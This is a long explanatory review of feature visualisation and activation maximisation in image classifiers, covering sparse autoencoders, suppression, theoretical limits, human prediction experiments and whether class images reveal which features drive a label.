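A sparse autoencoder learns units of this kind from a layer's codes. Its first half computes the new activations as above, taking weighted sums and replacing negative totals with zero. Its second half rebuilds the original code from these activations. Training penalises large activations as well as errors in the rebuilt code. To visualise one of the new units, researchers follow the gradient of its activation back through the autoencoder and the network to the pixels.

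The new units correctly identify pictures that contain only one of the three things, but a search is not limited to such pictures. An image that maximises z_cat contains a cat, a car and a book, and activates the unit three times as strongly as a cat alone. So a unit that separates features well on ordinary pictures can still have a maximising image that mixes them, unless a prior keeps the search close to ordinary pictures.

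In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) visualised such units alongside the original neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, the image classifier that *Feature Visualization* also used. One neuron responded to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three units, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that this last unit was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties on activation. In these, the double-curve unit responded less and the two single-curve units responded more. The autoencoder also found detectors for curve orientations that no single neuron covered. Gorton chose these cases as examples and did not measure how typical they were.

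*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) compared neurons with directions more systematically, using 481 participants and two classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. The directions came from an older method related to the sparse autoencoder, one that expresses a layer's codes as sums of directions without negative weights. Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated a neuron or a direction, and nine contrasting ones, then chose which of two further photographs matched the first nine. Participants did better with directions than with neurons, and the advantage was greater in deeper layers.

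This experiment used real photographs, so its result is about the units rather than maximising images of them. For each neuron, Colin and colleagues learned ten directions from the 300 photographs that activated it most, and tested only the one that was most often the strongest. The experiment therefore shows that one part of what a neuron responds to is easier to recognise than the whole, but not that the ten parts together account for the neuron.

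Directions from a sparse autoencoder may not match whole features either. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes two common problems. In feature splitting, a larger autoencoder replaces one broad unit with several narrower ones. In feature absorption, the unit for a general feature stops responding to some special cases. For example, a unit for dogs might not respond to poodles because another unit does. The dog unit's maximising image could be a perfect picture of a dog without showing that the unit misses poodles.

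Neurons are not always the worse choice. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the neurons in one part of a language model gave as sparse a description of its computations as sparse autoencoders did. Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, as the LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. If u₁ = cat + car and u₂ = cat − car, each neuron mixes two features, but there are no more features than neurons, and adding or subtracting the two activations separates the features perfectly.

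A recognisable maximising image is not good evidence that a researcher has found the right unit. According to *Feature Visualization*, even the images for random directions in a layer often look interpretable, though less often than those for single neurons.

### What suppresses a unit

A unit that detects bananas should respond to bananas and should not respond to a duck's bill, which is also yellow and curved. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) uses this example to argue that what a unit rejects is part of what it detects. Suppose the unit computes

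a = max(0, y − f)

where *y* is the amount of yellow curved shape and *f* is the amount of feathers. A banana gives 1 and a duck gives 1 − 1 = 0. The maximising image shows a yellow curve without feathers. It looks the same as the maximising image of a cruder unit that computes *y* alone and responds to ducks as strongly as to bananas.

Searching for the image that suppresses the unit most can still miss images where suppression changes the activation. The final activation can't go below zero, so this search has to use the total before negative values become zero. For the banana unit, the lowest total is −1, for a picture of feathers with no yellow curve. The activation for that picture would be zero even without the feathers. Feathers change the activation only when a yellow curve is also present, as in a picture of a duck.

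The paper therefore studies maximally tense images, which strongly excite and suppress the unit at the same time. For a duck, the excitatory contribution is 1 and the suppressive contribution is −1. Separating them shows both what the unit would have responded to and what prevented the response.

Superposition can produce the same pattern without any meaningful suppression. The unit z_car = max(0, u₁ − u₂) from the previous example receives contributions of 1 and −1 for a picture of a cat, just as the banana unit does for a duck. These cancel because cats and cars share a neuron, which doesn't imply that cats resemble cars in a way the network has to correct.

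Searching for the lowest activation makes more sense for units that have a resting level above zero or can go below zero, as a classifier's logits can. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) studies neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys, many of which fire steadily even without a preferred stimulus. Particular features reduce their firing, and these are not just the absence of the preferred ones. The researchers screened 1.2 million ImageNet photographs with a network that predicts each neuron's response, and selected the most and least activating ones. They first gave all the photographs the same overall magnitude within the area the neuron responds to, so that differences in contrast could not explain the results.

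Bladon and Bent's results also include suppression. Their best image for the face region lowered the predicted activity of the scene region to −0.147, where 0 is the average level, and their best image for the scene region lowered that of the face region to −0.125. However, their search rewarded both high activity in the target region and low activity in the rest of the brain, which may have contributed to these values. The image of parallel lines does not show that faces suppress the scene region.

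### What the highest and lowest activations leave open

Even if researchers knew exactly which image activates a unit most and which activates it least, they might not be able to predict how it responds to any other image. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, proved this for a wide range of functions. They treat a unit as a function *f* whose inputs and outputs all lie between 0 and 1. An ideal visualisation supplies four things:

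Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

These are the inputs with the lowest and highest activations, and those two activations. Researchers have less than this in practice, since a real search may miss the highest activation. Can any rule *D* use these four things to predict f(x) for a new input?

Geirhos and colleagues consider three kinds of prediction, each less demanding than the one before: the exact activation, the activation to within a chosen error, and whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. One rule is always available, which is to guess halfway between the minimum and the maximum for every input. This guess is never wrong by more than half the range, but it needs no pictures at all, only the two activations. The theorem says that for many kinds of function, no rule can guarantee anything better. For every *D* and every *f* of such a kind, there is another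 function f′ of the same kind with Φ(f′) = Φ(f) and

max over x of |f′(x) − D(Φ(f′))(x)| ≥ (f′_max − f′_min)/2

To see why, suppose *x* is the share of a picture that is covered in fur, and compare three units:

| Activation | No fur (x = 0) | Half fur (x = 0.5) | All fur (x = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x¹⁰ | 0 | 0.001 | 1 |
| x | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰ | 0 | 0.999 | 1 |

All three activations rise steadily with the amount of fur, and the units have the same minimising and maximising images. Yet one unit hardly responds until fur fills most of the picture, and another responds almost fully to a picture that is half fur. Any single guess at the activation for the half-fur picture is wrong by at least 0.499 for one of these two units. The minimising and maximising images don't even show whether that activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Replacing the power 10 with a larger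 one brings the unavoidable error as close to 0.5 as we like.

Knowing more about the unit helps less than we might expect:

| Knowledge about the unit | Exact activation? | Within a chosen error? | Closer to maximum or minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No |
| It is a neural network, even one trained to minimise its average error | No | No | No |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No | No |
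| It only rises or only falls | No | No | No |
| It is convex (it never goes above a straight line between two of its points) | No | No | No |
| Its steepness has a known limit | No | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It is a weighted sum of two or more inputs, plus a constant | No | No | No |
| It is a multiple of one input, plus a constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

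"No" means that prediction is not guaranteed, although some functions of that kind may be predictable. For convex functions, the theorem guarantees an error of a quarter of the range instead of half.

The unit in the example of coarse and fine patterns was also a weighted sum, and its maximising image revealed the weights under a size limit. In the row for weighted sums, each input has its own limit instead, so the maximising image shows only which inputs to raise and which to lower, not how much each one matters. For example, 0.9x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 0.1 and 0.1x₁ − 0.9x₂ + 0.9 are both highest at (1, 0), with an activation of 1, and lowest at (0, 1), with an activation of 0, but at (1, 1) the first gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1. Geirhos and colleagues note that a penalty during the search could make such a unit predictable. A prior can therefore add information about a unit as well as obscure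 it.

A limit on steepness helps because it prevents sudden changes between the known points. If an activation goes from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, and its slope never exceeds 1.2, then its value at *x* = 0.5 must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. With a limit of 2 or more, it could be anything from 0 to 1. The tiny changes that produce adversarial examples suggest that image classifiers can be very steep.

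The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows only that maximising images alone cannot rule out the possibility that they usually mislead people. It also defines a rule's error as its largest error on any possible input, and most possible inputs are noise, so a rule that worked for nearly every photograph could still fail. After seeing a unit's maximising and minimising images, people predict better than chance which of two photographs activates it strongly, although the photographs in that task were extreme cases. Geirhos and colleagues reply that people can succeed on units that happen to suit their way of reading the pictures, but cannot know in advance which units those are.

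Trained units may well be easier to predict than the theorem requires. The functions in the proof are very simple, so we can't rule out that a network would learn them, but nobody knows how often trained units resemble them. Geirhos and colleagues leave this question open, though they did measure how one trained classifier processes maximising images and photographs.

Researchers rarely rely on a single maximising image. But adding more images with high activation, including the dataset examples that activate a unit most, does not remove the difficulty, because two functions can share several peaks and differ everywhere else. Examples with moderate activation are much more useful here, since one half-covered picture would be enough to tell the three fur units apart. Gorton divided the range from zero to each unit's highest observed activation into ten equal intervals and sampled photographs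 from each. Such a sample shows how the unit responds to ordinary pictures between the extremes, but it may not show which of the things in a photograph caused the response.

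## Do maximising images predict how a network treats ordinary images?

The theorem of Geirhos and colleagues leaves open how often units in trained networks are hard to predict from their maximising images, a question only experiments can answer. Some researchers have compared a network's activations on maximising images with its activations on photographs. Others have shown people the maximising images and asked them to predict how a unit responds to a photograph.

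### Comparing activations inside the network

In 2023, Geirhos and colleagues used the method from *Feature Visualization* to make class images for InceptionV1, then compared how the network processes these images and photographs. They maximised logits rather than internal units because it is clear what a logit should respond to. If the class image for cats explains how the network recognises cats in photographs, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

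They measured the similarity of two codes in each layer by Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the units by activation for each input and compares the two rankings. It is 1 if the order is the same and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Photographs of different classes already have something in common, such as a blue sky, and photographs of the same class never match perfectly. Geirhos and colleagues therefore rescaled the result:

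score = (r_image − r_different) / (r_same − r_different)

Here r_image is the average correlation between a class image and photographs of its class, r_same is the average between two photographs of the same class, and r_different is the average between photographs of two different classes. Suppose that in some layer two cat photographs have a correlation of 0.5, a cat and an aeroplane 0.4, and the class image for cats and a cat photograph 0.41. The score is then (0.41 − 0.4)/(0.5 − 0.4) = 0.1.

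Averaged over classes, the score stayed near 0 through about the first two thirds of InceptionV1's layers and rose only in the last third. So in most of the network, the class image for cats was no more similar to photographs of cats than photographs of pizzas or aeroplanes were. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

The low scores in the middle layers count most against using class images to explain how a network recognises a class. A class image could reasonably differ from photographs in colour and texture, which matter most in the early layers. But many middle-layer units respond to parts of objects, and an image that explains how a network recognises cats ought to contain parts of cats. The rise in the last layers is weaker evidence of similar processing than it appears, because the search explicitly raises the logit that those layers feed into. Similar activations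 there can still arise through different units in earlier layers.

Geirhos and colleagues regard this check as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a class image. If an image reaches a high logit through different units from those that photographs activate, it can't explain how the network treats photographs. But an image can share activations with photographs because both contain features that don't affect the logit, which might include the anglers' hands in photographs of fish. A picture of the fish alone would match less well, even if it better showed what affects the logit, so a somewhat lower score isn't always a fault.

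### Class images with more natural activations

Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, replied that class images can pass this check if the search uses different priors. Their search changes pixels directly, because they found that searching over waves made the images less representative of their class. It starts from an image for which the network gives every class roughly the same probability, and it penalises large differences between neighbouring pixels. It also transforms the image much more than the older method did, shifting it by up to half its width, resizing it by up to 30% and rotating it by up to 180 degrees.

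They tested 11 ImageNet classes on ResNet-18 and InceptionV1. For each class, they averaged the codes of 100 photographs and measured how strongly other codes correlated with that average. The table gives the means over all layers.

| Compared with the average code of a class | ResNet-18 | InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|
| Class image made by their method | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Photographs of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
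| Photographs of different classes | 0.41 | 0.40 |

They also showed results from the older method for three classes on ResNet-18. Its class images had correlations of 0.33 for a mosquito net, 0.22 for an Alaskan malamute and 0.31 for a flute, compared with 0.61, 0.53 and 0.54 for their own method.

This is good evidence that the unnatural activations came largely from the older method's priors, but weaker evidence that the new images show what the network does with photographs. Tagade and Rumbelow tried 125 combinations of movements and kept the one with the highest correlation, so they partly selected their method for its score on the test. They tuned it on ResNet-18 with goldfish, which were not among the 11 classes, so the improvement at least extends beyond that case.

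The comparison with an average also explains how a class image can appear more typical of a class than real photographs do. Suppose that half of the photographs of a class give the code (4, 0) and the other half give (0, 4). Their average is (2, 2). An image with that code matches the average exactly, while the code of every photograph differs from the average by 2 in both units.

Their uncombined measurements also reveal a weakness in the original test. The correlations for same-class and different-class photographs are close together in most layers and separate clearly only near the end of the network. A scale that runs from one correlation to the other therefore magnifies small differences in the layers where the older images did worst.

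Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations mislead while its behaviour on ordinary images stays practically the same. Tagade and Rumbelow do not address this kind of deliberate deception.

In 2025, Görgün and colleagues made a related comparison on ResNet50, using the codes from just before the logits. They plotted photographs of five dog breeds and the class images for those breeds on a two-dimensional map that keeps similar codes close together. The photographs formed five clusters. The images from the 2017 method all landed on one spot far from any photograph, while those from their own method, VITAL, landed in the middle of the right clusters. We should expect this of VITAL, since its search matches the activations of photographs. Images from DeepInversion, which also uses the statistics of activations, landed in the right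 clusters too. But Görgün and colleagues found it hard to recognise a dog in them, so natural activations evidently don't guarantee a recognisable picture.

### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) was the first study to measure how well people can predict the activations of internal units. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1 and nine that activated it very little. They then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's range, and chose the one they thought activated it more. The 18 images were dataset examples in some trials and synthetic images made with the method from *Feature Visualization* in others.

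The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with dataset examples. With dataset examples, they also answered almost four seconds faster on average and felt more confident. Without any images to guide them, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 participants, who scored 72% with synthetic images and 91% with dataset examples. When these participants saw only a single strongly activating image, which is how publications often present a unit, they scored about 65% with a synthetic image and 73% with a dataset example.

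Participants' practical experience with neural networks made no significant difference. It also made little difference whether the researchers picked channels at random or for their especially clear images, so the attractive examples in publications may not be far from typical in this respect. Participants disagreed widely about how intuitive the synthetic images were, and a few found them exhausting to interpret.

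Dataset examples might seem to have an unfair advantage, because the two images to choose between were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want explanations of how a network behaves on natural images. That is a good answer if the aim is prediction. But with photographs such as the bird on a branch, participants could choose correctly without knowing which part the channel was responding to.

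### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Supporters of maximising images expect them to help with this problem, because the search should add only what raises the activation. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* by asking people to predict the effect of an intervention.

Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1, each with a 90 by 90 pixel square covered in a plain colour. In one copy, the square was placed where it reduced the activation most, and in the other, where it left the activation as high as possible. Participants had to say which copy activated the channel more. If a channel responds to dogs' eyes, for example, they should choose the copy in which the eyes are still visible.

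The study had 323 crowd workers, each of whom saw only one kind of guiding image. Its two first authors also completed every version, to estimate how well people could do if they fully understood the task.

| Images that participants saw first | Crowd workers | The two researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising images | 68% | 69% |
| Dataset examples | 67% | 73% |
| A mixture of both | 67% | 68% |
| Dataset examples, blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
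| None | 60% | 62% |

All four kinds of image helped the crowd workers a little, and the differences between them were not significant, even though the task was designed around the supposed strength of maximising images.

People who were shown no example images still scored 60%, well above chance, so people can often guess which part of a photograph matters. The researchers also calculated the scores of some simple rules that use no information about the channel. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered gave 63%, and so did choosing the copy in which the square hid the less varied area. These scores are within about five points of those of people who had studied nine maximising images.

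Results also varied greatly between channels. People found one channel easy, which seemed to respond to a yellow and black pattern, but they scored close to or slightly above chance on most. The square's fixed size and shape limit what the test can show, because a square may cover only part of the important feature or also hide other things. People tended to do better when the two copies differed more in activation.

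Both studies used maximising images from *Feature Visualization*, and a better method might have helped participants more. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a test of MACO, the method that fixes the magnitudes of an image's waves. The test closely followed the 2021 design. It involved 174 participants and three networks: VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. Both the kind of visualisation and the network significantly affected the odds of a correct answer. Because one group saw no visualisation, this result alone does not establish that one method is better than another.

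### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

Researchers developed much of activation maximisation on InceptionV1, a network from 2014. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) therefore repeated the choice between two photographs with nine networks. The smallest was InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, and the largest ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. The others were four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet (ResNet-50, a wider version of it, a version trained to resist adversarial examples, and DenseNet-201), a vision transformer, and two networks trained in the style of CLIP on 400 million images. More than 1900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units, and about 76,000 of the answers passed all the quality checks.

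With dataset examples, people chose correctly about 80% of the time on every network. They did no better on larger networks or on networks trained on larger datasets, and they did slightly worse on ConvNeXt and the vision transformers than on InceptionV1. Maximising images were less helpful than dataset examples on every network where the study tested both. The study did not test maximising images on the vision transformers, for which there was no generally accepted way to make them.

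Among the networks tested, maximising images tended to be less helpful for the more accurate classifiers. They were substantially more helpful for the ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for the ordinary one, which fits the explanation that a search on an ordinary network exploits many tiny changes that mean nothing to people. Even for the resistant network, dataset examples were far more helpful.

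All these trials used photographs from the very top and bottom of a unit's range. The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two networks, the ordinary ResNet-50 and its CLIP counterpart, by taking the more activating photograph from around the 99th percentile of ImageNet activations instead of the very top. People's performance fell almost to chance with maximising images. It also dropped sharply with dataset examples, but stayed higher.

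This result limits what maximising images can predict more than any other result so far, because a network almost always deals with photographs below that level. The three units that respond differently to a half-furry picture show how prediction can fail even when the extremes are clear. Alternatively, a unit may respond to one feature in the most extreme photographs and to a different one in the rest. The researchers found that activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly. This gives no sign of separate groups but does not rule them out, because two features can cause overlapping ranges of activation.

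Even the high scores on the easy task may exaggerate how well people understood the units. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues point out in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) that people can find the right answer by elimination. If the least activating examples show corn, participants can reject a photograph of corn without knowing what the unit responds to.

To measure this effect, they repeated trials from the 2023 study but replaced the most activating examples with photographs from the middle of the ranking, number 25,000 out of 50,000. These photographs reveal almost nothing about the unit, yet participants still chose correctly in 60.0% of trials for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32. The original scores with the most activating examples were 83% and 80%, which made ResNet-50 seem easier to understand. But the gain over the new baselines is larger for the transformer,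 at about 27 points compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

### Newer trials

Görgün and colleagues tested VITAL in two studies with human participants in 2025. In the first, 58 participants rated how well images matched a class name or a set of photographs, and described other images in their own words. VITAL's images received much higher ratings than MACO's, and participants' descriptions of its class images were closer to the correct class names. These tasks measure whether people recognise what an image depicts, not whether they can predict what a unit will do.

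The second study is closer to a test of prediction. It used the design with covered photographs, had 42 participants, and examined four logits and nine internal units of ResNet50.

| Method | Correct for logits | Correct for internal units |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | – |
| MACO | 93% | 89% |
| Fourier (2017) | 90% | 87% |

VITAL did best on the internal units, but the differences are small. If each person saw one method's image per unit, as the reported layout suggests, VITAL's lead over MACO is about 8 answers out of 126. The 2017 method scored 87% here, compared with 68% in the 2021 study, so this test must have been much easier, perhaps because of the units chosen. Görgün and colleagues report no results for people who saw no images or who saw dataset examples. Without results for dataset examples, we can't tell whether VITAL's synthetic images add anything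 to the photographs used to make them.

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with tasks that participants could not solve by elimination. They studied directions from sparse autoencoders in six vision transformers, two trained on labelled ImageNet photographs and four general-purpose models. For each direction, participants saw a MACO image, nine strongly activating photographs, and heatmaps showing where the direction responded in those photographs. Some participants then clicked where they expected a response in a new photograph, while others described the direction in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covered about 13,400 answers from 377 people.

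A click on a spot with an average response scores 50, and a click on the spot with the strongest response scores 100. The table gives the median score for clicks and the average confidence in the descriptions.

| Model | Score for clicks | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (labelled photographs) | 86.0 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (labelled photographs) | 80.3 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 3.41 |
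| SigLIP | 71.4 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 3.68 |

People could therefore often predict where a direction would respond in a photograph they had never seen, and they did better on models whose directions responded to small, well-defined areas. But they always saw the MACO image together with photographs and heatmaps, so the study can't show how much the MACO image helped.

Participants felt most confident about DINOv2 (last column), but its descriptions agreed least with one another, and other participants' clicks were least accurate on it. High clarity ratings, such as those in the first VITAL study, are therefore poor evidence that people have understood a unit correctly.

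### Exploring and confirming

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using maximising images to suggest hypotheses about a unit (exploratory use), but not as evidence that those hypotheses are true (confirmatory use). They also recommend always combining the images with other methods, such as dataset examples. In a conference poster, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues likewise describe generating hypotheses as the method's best use.

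Experiments on people support using maximising images to decide what to test, but not as a substitute for testing. The images helped people choose between extreme photographs, so they carry information about ordinary images. However, they hardly helped with slightly less extreme photographs, and they helped people predict the effect of an intervention no more than dataset examples did.

Tagade and Rumbelow object that ordinary test sets don't offer certainty either, because two networks can agree on every test photograph and still differ on a later one. They too present class images as a complement to such tests, not a replacement, and their case study shows how to use the two together.

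ResNet-18's class image for an academic gown prominently showed a light-skinned face. Its image for a mortarboard, the flat cap worn with the gown, showed a face only faintly. The researchers predicted from this that the network would recognise gowns less reliably on darker-skinned people and would misclassify mortarboards as gowns when a face was visible. In photographs they collected to check, the network correctly classified 72.5% of gowns on lighter-skinned people and 60% on darker-skinned people. With 50 photographs in each group, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

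The second prediction was better supported. Accuracy on mortarboards fell from 92.3% in photographs without a face to 70.5% in those with one, and the average probability that the network gave to "academic gown" rose from 0.05 to 0.25. Tagade and Rumbelow drew the prediction from the class images but needed photographs to test it. Photographs with faces may also differ from those without in many other ways, such as how large the cap appears. To establish that the faces caused the mistakes, they would have had to add faces to the same photographs or remove them.

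## Can an image made for a class show which features drive that class?

Researchers have examined class images for clues to which features drive a class since 2013, when Simonyan and colleagues made the first such images for an ImageNet classifier. Their method penalised large pixel values, and each image tended to combine several aspects of the class's appearance.

*Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), presented images made for the dumbbell class. In these images, muscular arms were attached to the weights. The researchers concluded that the network had not fully learned what is essential to a dumbbell. They suggested this might be because the training photographs never included a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

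The pictures are good evidence that the network associated arms with dumbbells. The prior only favoured images with statistics like those of natural ones, such as correlated neighbouring pixels, so it couldn't have produced an arm by itself. The arms must have come from the network's gradient, so adding them probably raised the dumbbell logit during the search.

But the pictures don't show whether a dumbbell lying on the floor gets a lower score, whether an arm without a dumbbell gets the label, or whether arms raise the logits of other classes just as much. The explanation about the training photographs was also a guess, which someone could check by looking through the photographs.

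*Salient ImageNet* (2021) calls features "core" if they are always part of an object and "spurious" if they tend to appear with it. An arm is therefore a spurious feature of a dumbbell. This label describes dumbbells and doesn't show how much the network depends on arms, a question with more than one reasonable answer.

### Three answers for one photograph

Suppose a dumbbell logit depends on three features: a short handle, an arm and hexagonal ends. The closest competing class is barbell, whose logit rises just as much with the arm but doesn't depend on the other two features. In a typical photograph of a dumbbell, a hand hides most of the handle, the arm is large and the ends are in full view.

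| | Handle | Arm | Hexagonal ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for dumbbell | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight for barbell | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Amount in the photograph | 0.2 | 2 | 1 |
| Contribution to the dumbbell logit | 0.6 | 2 | 1 |
| Contribution to the lead over barbell | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |

The dumbbell logit is 3.6, which is 1.6 higher than the barbell logit of 2. One more unit of the handle feature would raise the dumbbell logit by 3, while one more unit of either other feature would raise it by 1. The handle therefore drives the class if "drives the class" means "would raise the score most".

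However, the photograph shows very little of the handle. The arm is the main source of the dumbbell score, supplying 2 of the 3.6 points, but it adds the same 2 points to barbell. Without the arm, the logits would be 1.6 for dumbbell and 0 for barbell, so dumbbell's lead would still be 1.6. The hexagonal ends contribute most of that lead, 1 point.

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) make a similar distinction in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. They use activations to show what a network detects, the gradient to show what would change its behaviour, and the product of the two to show what caused its present behaviour. They write that maximising images help to show what a network detects, but not why it reached a decision.

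A class image mostly reflects the weights. When the total size of the three amounts is limited, the image with the highest dumbbell logit contains handle, arm and ends in the proportions 3 : 1 : 1. The arm is as prominent as the hexagonal ends, although it doesn't help the network distinguish dumbbells from barbells. A picture like Google's could therefore come from a network in which arms don't affect the choice between these two labels.

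Maximising the probability instead of the logit would remove the arm here. With two classes, the probability depends only on the lead, so the best image has the proportions 3 : 0 : 1. Simonyan and colleagues chose to maximise the logit, which also brings in features that support several classes equally. They also tried maximising the probability, but the pictures were less clear.

The proportions also depend on how easily the search can draw each feature. Suppose that a pixel change of a given size can add twice as much arm as handle or ends. If the total pixel change is limited, the search changes the pixels for the three features in the proportions 3 : 2 : 1, and the image contains the features as 3 : 4 : 1. The arm is now the most prominent feature, although the classifier's weights are the same.

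A prior based on ordinary photographs changes the result again, because it favours features that vary a lot. If the amounts of handle, arm and ends have variances of 0.04, 1 and 0.25, reweighting ordinary images towards a higher dumbbell logit with β = 1 raises the average amounts by 0.12, 1 and 0.25. The arm again ranks first, and the handle ranks last despite having the largest weight.

### Evidence against a class, redundancy and interactions

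Real classifiers are more complicated than this example, in which every weight is positive or zero and every feature acts independently. Suppose a long bar has a weight of −2 for dumbbell. This weight doesn't affect the score of a dumbbell photograph, which contains no long bar, but it could stop the network from calling a barbell a dumbbell. The class image contains no long bar either, and it would look the same if the weight were zero.

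Features can also be redundant. Suppose a church logit is max(*s*, *g*), where *s* is the amount of steeple and *g* the amount of stained glass, and both equal 1 in a photograph. Removing either feature alone leaves the logit at 1, while removing both lowers it to 0. Someone who removed one feature at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

When features interact, the losses from removing each one separately can add up to more than the whole logit. Suppose a dumbbell logit is *h* + *h*·*a*, so that an arm (*a*) counts only when a handle (*h*) is present. If both are 1, the logit is 2. Removing the arm lowers it by 1 and removing the handle lowers it by 2, for a total of 3. Adding an arm to an empty picture doesn't change the logit, even though removing the arm from the complete picture halves it.

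*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* acknowledges that such interactions might undermine attempts to divide an output among its causes. It considers the division safer between neighbouring layers, where the relationship is almost linear, than between the pixels and the output. In many classifiers the logits are exactly linear in the activations just before them, so we can divide a logit exactly among those activations, but this doesn't tell us what each activation responds to in the image.

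### Combining positive and negative weights

A logit adds some activations and subtracts others, so looking only at the units that support a class can be misleading. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (Shu, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, studies this with a form of feature inversion that produces a separate picture for each channel.

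The method takes the activations that a photograph causes in one channel and passes them backwards through the network, using the same derivatives that give the gradient. Small correction modules rescale and shift the signal between stages. They are trained to rebuild photographs from a weighted sum of channel pictures, while the classifier stays fixed.

Shu then combined the channel pictures using the classifier's weights for the class it had chosen:

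X_class = Σ over channels i of w_i·V_i

where V_i is the picture for channel *i* and w_i is its weight. To measure how far a picture concentrates on the object, Shu calculated the share of its energy, meaning its squared pixel values, that fell within the object's outline. For bird photographs and the classifier ConvNeXt-Base, the share was 0.425 for the channels with positive weights and 0.425 for those with negative weights. For the sum of all channels it was 0.722. The objects covered roughly 40% to 55% of the image area, so neither part on its own concentrated on the bird at all.

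An example with four-pixel pictures shows how this can happen. Suppose the first two pixels belong to the object and the last two to the background. One channel has the picture (3, 1, 2, 2) and a weight of 1, and another has the picture (1, 3, 2, 2) and a weight of −1. In each picture, the object has 10/18 of the energy, or 56%. Their weighted sum is (2, −2, 0, 0), which has all its energy on the object because the identical backgrounds cancel out.

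Shu's explanation is that the channel pictures for a photograph share most of their content. For the bird photographs, one shared pattern accounted for 77% of the channel pictures' energy on average, compared with at most 15% in control data. The same increase in concentration appeared in all four convolutional classifiers tested, on photographs of birds and of pets, but not in a vision transformer tested on pets.

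If the account is right, the images that maximise the units with the largest positive weights could all contain background that the negative weights later cancel. But this cancellation happens in the reconstructed pictures, which the classifier never computes. The correction modules may also contribute to the shared content. At each training step they rebuild photographs from only eight sampled channels, which rewards them for making each channel show the whole scene. Without this training, the energy was spread almost as widely, but the reconstructions barely resembled the photographs. A sum that concentrates on the bird therefore doesn't show that the background has no effect on the logit.

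### Adding or removing the feature in a picture

The most direct way to test whether a feature affects a class is to change the input. Covering the arm in the dumbbell photograph would lower the dumbbell logit by 2 but leave the label and its lead over rival classes unchanged, so researchers need to record the rival logits too. Inserting an arm into a photograph without a dumbbell instead tests whether the arm can produce the label by itself.

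Researchers often automate the first kind of test by removing pixels in order of their supposed importance and recording the probability of the class. Shu ranked the pixels of bird photographs by their strength in the weighted sum of channel pictures. The probability during removal averaged 0.164, compared with 0.409 for the best of three established methods, so this ranking found pixels that mattered more to the output. But a partly erased photograph looks unlike anything in the training data, which may account for some of the fall in probability.

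Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, avoided artificial edits by looking for real photographs that contained a suspected feature but not the object. They first divided each logit into parts that they could visualise separately. For each neuron in the layer before the logits, they multiplied its activation by its weight for the class. They then found the combinations of these products that varied most among the training photographs of the class. Let α_l(x) be the contribution of combination *l*, measured relative to the average photograph of the class. The logit is then

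f(x) = Σ over l of α_l(x) + constant

A maximising image was made for each of the 128 combinations that varied most. Each search started from plain grey and could change the image only by a limited amount. The searches used a classifier trained to resist adversarial examples, because an ordinary one would have produced meaningless noise.

For each class, a person inspected the ten combinations whose images the classifier gave the highest probability of belonging to that class. The search maximised only α_l, so this selection also took the other classes into account. The person also looked at the five training photographs with the largest contributions and at heatmaps of the relevant areas. Labelling all 1000 ImageNet classes took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained in 233 classes.

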